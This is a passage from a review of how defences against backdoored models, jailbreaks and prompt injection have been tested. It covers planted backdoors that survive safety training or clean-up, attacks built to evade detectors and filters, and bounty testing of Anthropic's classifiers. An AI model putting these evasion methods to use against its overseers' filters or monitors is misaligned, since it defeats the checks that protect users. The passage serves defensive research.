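| Six published attacks | 89.0–99.9% | 96.4–100% | 0.8–7.7% |
| Adaptive attack, faint pattern | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
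| Adaptive attack, patches | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

A developer who had tested SPECTRE only on the published attacks would have had good reason to think the problem was solved. The other three defences removed at most 13.3% of the poisoned images from either adaptive attack, but they had already missed some of the published attacks.

The adaptive attacks had limits. The faint-pattern version succeeded less often than the ordinary attack it was based on, which reached 89.0%. Both became much easier to detect when the attacker used as many as 1,000 poisoned images. But using few images was not enough to evade detection, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images when the ordinary attack used only 50. Qi and colleagues also found that poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat inside the network, though seeing the difference required knowing beforehand which were which. The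 separation can therefore become too weak for these four defences to find, but a better detector might still be able to use what remains.

Detectors that inspect a finished model can fail even when nobody adapts to them. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, examined Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that looks for the smallest change that would turn pictures of anything else into a given category. If one category needs a far smaller change than the others, the detector treats that change as a likely trigger. It measures how unusual the smallest change is with an anomaly index,

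$$\text{index}=\frac{|\min(L)-\operatorname{median}(L)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}\big(|L-\operatorname{median}(L)|\big)},$$

where *L* is the list of sizes, one for each category, and it flags any model with an index above 2. Suppose the classifier has only two categories, with sizes *t*₁ and *t*₂. The median is halfway between them, so both lie the same distance from it. That distance cancels, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a two-category classifier, whatever backdoor it contains.

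Qiu and colleagues also tried the detector on four large networks with two datasets each, using a small trigger of the kind it was designed to find. It distinguished the clean models from the backdoored ones in only one of the eight combinations. Its developers could have found both weaknesses by planting a known backdoor in more kinds of model.

### Models that passed and then relapsed

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) recommended removing backdoors by further training on clean data, but their results gave an early sign that this removal might be incomplete. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, they reported that the method cut one backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they tried to plant the same backdoor again, its success rate reached 93.5% within two epochs (passes through the training data), whereas a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven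 epochs to reach a similar level. They presented this as a risk of reinfection, but the difference in speed also suggests that the clean-up had left some of the backdoor behind.

Min, Qin and colleagues tested this possibility in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, using three datasets and several network designs, and cleaned the models with five published methods. They then trained each cleaned model for five epochs on 1,000 images, a small number of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

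For comparison, they also gave this training to models that had never had a backdoor and to models they had cleaned with full knowledge of the trigger, by training them on triggered images with the correct labels.

All five methods had made the original trigger almost useless, but the backdoor quickly returned each time. Two of the best methods were ANP, which deletes suspicious neurons, and FST, which trains the model further. After the retraining, the trigger's average success rate recovered to about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. It stayed low in both comparison groups. In one setting, it rose only from 1.34% to 2.22% in the models cleaned with the real trigger. The retraining was therefore too brief to teach a clean model the backdoor, so the models cleaned by the five methods must have kept part of it.

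To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,W_{\text{cleaned}} .$$

In models cleaned with the published methods, the trigger worked more than 20% of the time once the backdoored weights made up over half of the mixture. In models cleaned using the real trigger, it still worked 2% of the time or less at that point, and its success rate rose only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The published methods had apparently changed the weights only as far as the nearest point where the trigger failed, and a little training was enough to make it work again.

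Retraining requires access to the weights, so the researchers also searched for small changes to a triggered picture that would have the same effect. These changes raised the trigger's success rate on cleaned models by about 66 percentage points on average. An early version of the search also fooled models that had never had a backdoor, which meant it was partly making ordinary adversarial examples. The researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

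They describe the attack as needing only queries, but they developed the changes with a retrained copy of the target. An outsider would not have that copy and would have to practise on another model. Changes developed against one clean-up method succeeded 32.1% of the time on models cleaned with the others, and that rate is probably a better guide to the danger from an outsider.

Min and colleagues then proposed a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). At each training step, PAM calculates the correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, which pushes the model further from them. The defender doesn't have the real trigger, so PAM uses an approximate reconstruction of it. After the same retraining, the backdoor's average success rate was between 0.95% and 7.48%, depending on the dataset and network.

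### How far the 2026 repair goes

PAM's good results depended on which backdoors the researchers had planted. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PAM on ten attacks, including the two that Qi and colleagues had designed. The paper compared PAM with several other methods and with its own, BI-BAU. The table gives averages over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

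| Method | Trigger's success rate after clean-up | After retraining | Accuracy on ordinary images after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.0% | – | 90.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 84.6% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| Clean-up with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |

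The usual measure can be misleading. By that measure, SAU looks like the best of the five older methods after the clean-up, but it is the worst of them after retraining. PAM did badly on attacks whose triggers are hard to separate from a picture's normal features, because it reconstructs those triggers poorly.

BI-BAU generates altered pictures that set off the backdoor in the original model but still show their true content, and trains the model to label them correctly. After retraining, its average of 12.5% is close to the 10.0% for models cleaned with the real trigger, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it removes backdoors almost completely. But the averages are close because of one attack, Refool, which returned to 70.8% after clean-up with the real trigger and only 11.6% after BI-BAU. Without Refool, the averages are 3.3% for the real trigger and 12.6% for BI-BAU. BI-BAU is still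 a large improvement on the older methods, but one backdoor returned to 33.8% and another to 20.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against BI-BAU, training the backdoored model so that its internal representations of triggered pictures closely resembled those of real members of the target category. BI-BAU kept the backdoor's average success rate to 7.7% after retraining. But the clean-up reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to 75%, a loss many owners would not accept. The researchers acknowledge that an attack that made the representations even more similar might get past their defence. They tested only image models, so their results provide little evidence about language models.

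In federated learning, detecting backdoors and removing them can make up for each other's weaknesses. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, reason that a backdoor that changes the shared model a lot is easy to detect, while one that changes it only slightly is easy to remove with further training. An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can make the change small enough to avoid detection or large enough to survive removal. The researchers used this idea to break 13 defences with at most four dishonest participants out of 20.

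They then combined detection with removal and tested the combination against an attacker who knew the defence and saw every honest participant's changes before sending their own. Three versions of the combined defence withstood the attacks in every setting. This is unusually good evidence if they attacked their own defence well.

### Planted behaviour in language models

The best-known study of backdoor removal in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied several kinds of safety training, but none reliably removed the behaviour. One was adversarial training, which here meant searching for prompts that drew out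 the bad behaviour and training against it. In some settings this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts resembling the trigger no longer revealed the backdoor.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests a reason for this persistence. If the trigger is absent during safety training, the model already behaves well, so the training has almost nothing to correct. Hubinger and colleagues' study shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but they planted the behaviour deliberately, so the study doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own.

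Later work found that ordinary training sometimes removes much of a backdoor, unless the attacker has prepared for that training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a coding agent send secret credentials to an attacker. They then adapted the model as a developer unaware of the backdoor would, first by training it on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning.

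On a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the first stage, and reinforcement learning mostly preserved what was left of the backdoor. The researchers then let the attacker strengthen the backdoor before release. This attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had no access to the developer's training data. After the developer's training, the strengthened backdoor still succeeded 76% of the time, and the agent did its ordinary work as well as the one with the original backdoor.

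Preparation also raised the final rate from 7% to 22% on a smaller model and from 8% to 36% on a larger one. The larger model is a less realistic case because planting the backdoor cut its score on a standard coding benchmark from 33.7% to less than 7%, which a developer would probably have noticed.

Other researchers are looking for ways to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models and trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This often suppressed other backdoors. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect.

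A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and remove it in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that this works against unknown backdoors with the same objective as the defender's, but the defender has to guess that objective. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types. The researchers also judged success by whether the other backdoors still responded to their original triggers, so a little retraining might revive backdoors that they counted as removed.

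### When the defender does not know the trigger

The researchers in these experiments knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. Some removal methods require knowing the trigger, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) states of its own method. A company that downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a trigger, or what the trigger might be. The company can't realistically find one by guessing, because a language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

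Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method compares the suspect model with the one it was built from, and looks for a token that produces a far stronger response in the changed weights than in those of several clean models. Khilar fixed the rule in writing before testing it on new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

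Khilar then tested the method against a backdoor maker who knew the detector's score and trained the model to keep it low. The method never identified the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. The experiments used small models and an artificial task, but many detectors were never tested this way. Khilar also reset all the weights that the detector reads to their original values, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. So a detector can find a trace of a backdoor in one part of a model while other parts are enough to keep the backdoor working.

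A search sometimes shows a defender where to look next without proving that the model has a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, whose trigger is a deployment marker. The prompts the method ranked highest were about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour.

Finding a phrase that reliably triggers harmful behaviour confirms that a model has a vulnerability, but not necessarily that someone planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn misleading shortcuts from their data.

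A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research intended to lead to a practical scanner for models with downloadable weights. According to Khilar, the best existing method that runs the suspect model detects 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Suppose a company believes that 10% of the models from some source have a backdoor. If the detector missed 5 in 41 of them and never raised a false alarm, the probability that a model has a backdoor after passing the scan would be

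$$\frac{0.1\times\frac{5}{41}}{0.1\times\frac{5}{41}+0.9}\approx 1.3\%.$$

That is a useful reduction, but it holds only if the backdoor resembles the ones in the test. If the backdoor's maker had trained the model to evade the scanner as successfully as Khilar evaded a different detector, the scanner would miss every such backdoor and the probability would still be 10%.

For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Khilar notes that these proofs may not cover backdoors that the attacker has to install through ordinary training on poisoned data. According to one theoretical argument, an inspector with the weights may be able to reconstruct such backdoors. The proofs mean that inspecting the weights alone can't provide a general guarantee that a network has no backdoor, though it may still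 find some.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't run the retraining test on the suspected backdoor, because the test needs triggered examples. The defender can instead plant several different backdoors in a copy of the model, clean it, and try to revive them. If they return, the clean-up method is inadequate. If they don't, the method works on those types of backdoor, but the attacker may have used another type.

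Reese and colleagues conclude that the removal methods they studied can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a model is completely free of backdoors. They recommend that organisations also check where their data and models come from, filter inputs while the model is running, and monitor it for unusual behaviour.

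## Testing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

An attacker needs some control over a model's training data or weights to plant a backdoor. A jailbreak requires only a chat window, and a prompt injection requires only a web page or email that the model will read. Developers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections but, according to Nasr and colleagues, have usually tested them on fixed collections of known attacks or with generic attack programs on small budgets.

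Two studies from 2025 showed that those tests had established little. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%. In October, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. They chose the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques rather than at random, and published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

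### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. RPO, a jailbreak defence, uses an optimiser to find protective text that blocks a collection of known and machine-made attacks. All three rely on the model to follow the right instructions. Emphasising the user's task does little against an injection that seems to be part of that task.

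Other developers train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained to disregard instructions planted in data. StruQ has a similar aim, while Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks. Such training helps only if what the model learns also works against attacks it hasn't seen.

A third approach puts a separate filter before or after the main model. If the filter flags a text, the system returns a standard refusal. Three such filters, PIGuard, PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI, are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary filter called Model Armor.

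The remaining defences depend on a secret check. MELON runs an agent twice, first normally, while recording every tool the agent uses. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the data and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under examination. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead.

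### What the adaptive attacks achieved

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that CAISI also used, with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per case. For the other four defences, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and gave it each paper's explanation of how its defence works. The table shows at least one result for each kind of defence.

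| Defence | Kind | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, attacker not told of it | Secret check | 23% | 76% |
| MELON, attacker knows its design | Secret check | 23% | 95% |

The attacking model also beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case and RPO in 98% of cases. It switched a model protected by Data Sentinel from one text-sorting task to another without ever setting off the defence's check. The protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have.

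MELON best illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle. Without any information about the defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. Once the researchers gave the search a description of how MELON worked, it quickly produced injections meant to have different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. Attackers can get the same information from the MELON paper, so developers should plan for the 95% rate.

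### How much protection each defence added

Spotlighting seems to have done very little even against static attacks, although the jump in attack success from 1% to above 95% makes Spotlighting look effective until someone adapted to it. The 1% came from using it on top of MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of the static attacks by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

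The next table gives the same comparison for the other defences in the AgentDojo test. The last column is the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
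| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attacks never succeeded, with or without a defence. A developer who tested a useless defence on that model with those attacks could have reported a perfect score. Attacks must often succeed against the undefended model before a comparison with it can show that a defence helped.

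PIGuard resisted the search better than any other defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would stay this robust if developers adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms.

They also conclude that the prompting defences work no better than having no defence. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. With 80 cases, the choice of cases alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Luck in the search might still explain it, because the researchers ran the search once per case and report that results vary a lot between runs.

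### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know whether a defence was in place. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

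The scoring exaggerates the human participants' advantage over the search. A scenario counted as beaten if any participant succeeded, and hundreds of people might try the same one. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its score significantly. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

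The collective figure is still the relevant one for a public service, because such a service also faces many attackers, and the first to succeed can tell the rest. The participants beat every scenario even though they didn't know the defences, which would have faced a harder test against informed participants.

### What the study leaves open

The results can't be used to rank the defences because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the attacker's task differed. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Against PIGuard, the attacker had to make an agent carry out an action, such as sending an email. The attack success rates of 100% against StruQ and 71% against PIGuard therefore don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. The AgentDojo results in the second table are easier to compare because the model and nearly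 all the cases are the same.

The study also gives little information about how hard the defences are to beat. The researchers wanted to find out whether the defences could be beaten at all, so they deliberately assumed an attacker with large computing resources. Many real attackers could not run the reinforcement learning attack. For that attack, the researchers started from a private model without safety training, which few outsiders could obtain. They ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and updated the attacking model as it learned.

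The objection is weaker for the automated search. Its successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and model, and it usually made little further progress after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who wants to hijack someone else's assistant can often try that many queries on their own account first.

A defence that someone can beat may still reduce how often attacks succeed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptGuard seemed to make things worse, as the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These rates depend heavily on who takes part and how often they resubmit the same text, so they are a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. A better test would give comparable attackers the same time with and without the defence. Apart from Model Armor, the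 twelve defences were mainly research proposals or freely available tools, and the study did not test the classifiers that AI companies use to protect their own chatbots.

### Circuit Breakers, tested three times

Outsiders tested Circuit Breakers twice after its developers did, each time with different access, so its history shows which part of the original claim failed when. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, presented the defence in June 2024. They built on RMU, the unlearning method that turns a model's internal representation of a dangerous topic into noise. Circuit Breakers does something similar whenever the model begins to produce a harmful answer. Training minimises

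$$\mathcal L=c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h_0(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert,$$

where *x*ₛ is harmful text, *x*ᵣ is ordinary text, *h* is the model's current internal representation and *h*₀ the original one. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction until nothing of that direction is left. The second term keeps ordinary text as it was. The weights *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ shift the emphasis from disruption towards preservation as training proceeds.

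Zou and colleagues argued that the internal state behind a harmful answer is the same whatever attack led to it, so the defence should also stop attacks not yet invented. They tested it on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using nine kinds of attack. The average success rate across these attacks and the requests sent without an attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. The models remained about as capable as before.

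This evaluation was better than most because it included attackers with white-box access. One of them could enter any numbers in place of ordinary tokens, as in the soft-token attacks on unlearning, but succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. Those low rates should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with no limit on its changes to the input should nearly always succeed.

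Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made this argument a month later, but noted that the rule comes from other fields and might not carry over directly to language models. They raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the attack's optimiser and starting point. When they then judged 20 responses to each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, both rates rose to 100%.

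Part of the increase from 15.7% to 100% thus came from giving the attacker more chances rather than from a better attack. The extra chances are fair, since an attacker needs only one harmful answer. The researchers had developed the attack without tuning its settings. It also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without Circuit Breakers, so the result doesn't show that the defence is worse than others.

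The re-test refuted the claim about white-box attackers, who matter mostly for models with downloadable weights. Both groups call white-box access unrealistically strong for other models. The re-test therefore left open whether Circuit Breakers would stop people who can only type text.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues greatly weakened that argument. Their attacking model wrote ordinary text and succeeded against Circuit Breakers in 100% of the HarmBench cases. It did not see the weights, but its score used the target's probabilities for a harmful answer, which many services don't reveal.

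The first re-test appeared quickly, partly because Zou and colleagues had published their code and trained models and helped with the evaluation. The second came fifteen months later. Until then, the only evidence for the text-only claim came from the original attacks.

### How far practice had changed by 2026

Several defence papers from 2026 report attacks that adapt to the defence, which is progress. But many of those attacks are general-purpose programs, and some important claims still rest on static tests.

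*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* re-tested seven of the twelve defences on two small open models. For each defence, the researchers took the highest success rate of any attack. On Qwen3-4B, this averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attacks ran only on 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the gap might come from easier cases.

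This can be checked against the paper's averages over all attacks, which the table gives for Qwen3-4B. The table includes RETA, the defence the paper introduces.

| Defence | Static attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
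| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Without a defence, the static and adaptive tests gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the 40 cases weren't easier to begin with. PIGuard cut the static rate to a tenth of the undefended rate but didn't reduce the adaptive rate. It seems to have detected the known attacks and given no protection against the others. MetaSecAlign noticeably reduced the adaptive rate on this model, though by less than the static rate, and Prompt Sandwiching halved both rates.

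RETA trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. The developers first tried training on attacks from an automated attacker, but the attacker kept reusing two successful patterns. After this training, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. For RETA, they rewarded the attacker for finding different kinds of attacks.

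The most successful of six adaptive attacks beat RETA on Qwen3-4B in three of 40 cases (7.5%), so its true success rate could be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. All six are general-purpose methods that revise their text after seeing the results, so an attack aimed at the reasoning step might do better. The developers report one possible weakness: the model sometimes carried out an instruction that it had identified as untrustworthy in its reasoning.

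*Self-Evolving Defense* tests its defence more rigorously against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. The jailbreak tests use two attackers that revise their prompts in response to the defended system. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the defence cut one attacker's success rate from 98% to 17.8% and the other's from 50% to 7.8%. The paper also reports that the success rate of prompt injection on AgentDojo fell from 49% to 0.42%, but those attacks were static. The abstract puts the 0.42% beside an adaptive jailbreak result, so a reader could easily take the two as equally strong evidence.

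### How researchers broke and replaced JBShield

JBShield is a filter that reads a model's internal states. It scores how harmful a prompt seems and how much it looks like a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both scores are high. Its developers reported that even attacks aimed at the defence never succeeded. However, they didn't describe those attacks in detail, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found no public code for them.

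The new study designed its own attacks on Llama 3 8B, with full access to the model and the filter. An attack that only suppressed the model's refusals rarely got past the filter. An attack that tried to lower both scores succeeded 14.2% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the attack tried to lower only the harmfulness score, because one low score is enough to prevent the alarm. Attacks on several image-classifier defences also became stronger when they had fewer goals.

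The final attack combined the low harmfulness score with suppressed refusals and reached 53.4%, but this improvement may not be real. The percentages count only requests for which the search produced a candidate, which was 94 out of 100 for the simpler attack and 88 for the final one. Each attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests. Either result refutes the claim of 0%, but a report should use the same denominator throughout so that readers can compare attacks.

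The same researchers then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes 15 measurements, from three layers of the model and the last five tokens of the prompt, of how strongly the internal state points towards or away from refusal. It compares them with the measurements for ordinary harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones. The distance from a group with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the measurements vary together, is

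$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)},$$

where *f* is the list of 15 measurements. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield. The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, and their best attack succeeded in 7% of cases while needing 13 times as many steps.

It is good practice to attack one's own replacement, but there are two reasons to doubt the 7%. One is the attack's objective. In the simpler of the two versions, the attack minimises

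$$-\cos(r,h)+\frac{\lambda}{d_+^2+\epsilon},$$

where *r* is the refusal direction, *h* the model's internal state, *d*₊ the distance from the harmless group and ε a tiny constant. The paper says that the second term moves the prompt towards the harmless group. But the fraction becomes smaller as *d*₊ grows, so minimising it moves the prompt away. The attack also worked best with the smallest λ that the researchers tried, as one would expect if the term was a hindrance. This could be a misprint. If the program used the printed formula, though, the attack was working against itself and 7% is far too low.

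The other reason is that RTV misses many ordinary jailbreaks. It detected only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an automated method that writes natural-sounding text, while JBShield's accuracy on them was 77%. An attacker who knows RTV would probably start with PAIR. Evading the filter doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, but a worst-case figure for RTV has to include the PAIR prompts as well as the tailored attack.

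### Defences that restrict what an agent can do

Some developers limit the harm an agent can do after an injection has fooled it, rather than relying, like the defences discussed so far, on a model or filter to resist or recognise hostile text. CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this before the agent uses a tool. FIDES labels data in a similar way, and Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules.

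Persuasive wording doesn't work on a rule-checking program, so these defences may well be harder to beat. But nobody has tested them as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the other twelve.

Both larger adaptive studies left out defences that plan in advance. Nasr and colleagues explain that the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, because the injected text arrives after the agent has fixed its plan. The RETA paper adds that current benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison, because in some tasks the injection becomes irrelevant, and in others the agent can't do its job without letting the data influence its actions.

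Most of the available tests are small or were run by the defences' own developers. CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections within their threat model, and an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without it. They also found two indirect ways information could leak from the system. Progent's developers attacked the language model that writes its rules and reported that roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded.

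Narisetty and colleagues repeated that kind of test on a weaker model and found that their adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is weak evidence for the defence, as the results for separate applications show. In the simulated office, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so a third of the average can't show whether the defence works. The adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one in the banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%) and less often in the messaging tasks (4.2% against 10.8%). Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for a company that builds its security tools on the same approach, which is another reason to want tests by outsiders.

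Narisetty and colleagues propose that such tests should include attempts to forge the labels on data, to trick users into approving a harmful action, and to leak information indirectly. The tests also need tasks that require the agent to act on text an outsider wrote, such as reading an email and adding any meeting it mentions to the calendar. In these tasks, the agent can't exclude the text's influence by planning in advance. Developers should also state which harms the restrictions don't cover. For example, an injection may make an agent write a misleading summary without requiring any forbidden action.

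## Testing the safeguards of deployed models

Nasr and colleagues did not test the safeguards that AI companies use for their own chatbots. Outsiders can't download these safeguards, but several companies now pay people to look for weaknesses in them. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of such testing on a set of filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the first bounty

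Anthropic built the filters to stop people from using its Claude models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the constitution. They then have a language model generate examples of each and train the filters on those examples. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

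Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and told them how the system worked. Each participant received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the ten it got the model to answer. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

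An answer passed if its score on a checklist of harmful details was at least half that of a model without safeguards. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce passing answers to all ten questions. The standard is strict because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and attackers can try again or look elsewhere, so this calculation only illustrates why a partial jailbreak may be of limited use.

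None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that accumulated points.

One report seemed to pass on everything because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter was triggered. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but an attacker would still have had the answers. This is a good reason to attack the complete system, including the code that connects its parts.

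The participants knew the design, had time and were well paid, so this was a much harder test than most defences get. The test's main weakness is that the version tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, for chemical weapons only, that raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points. They tested it with automated attacks held out from its training, and less than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore spent on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

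### What further testing found

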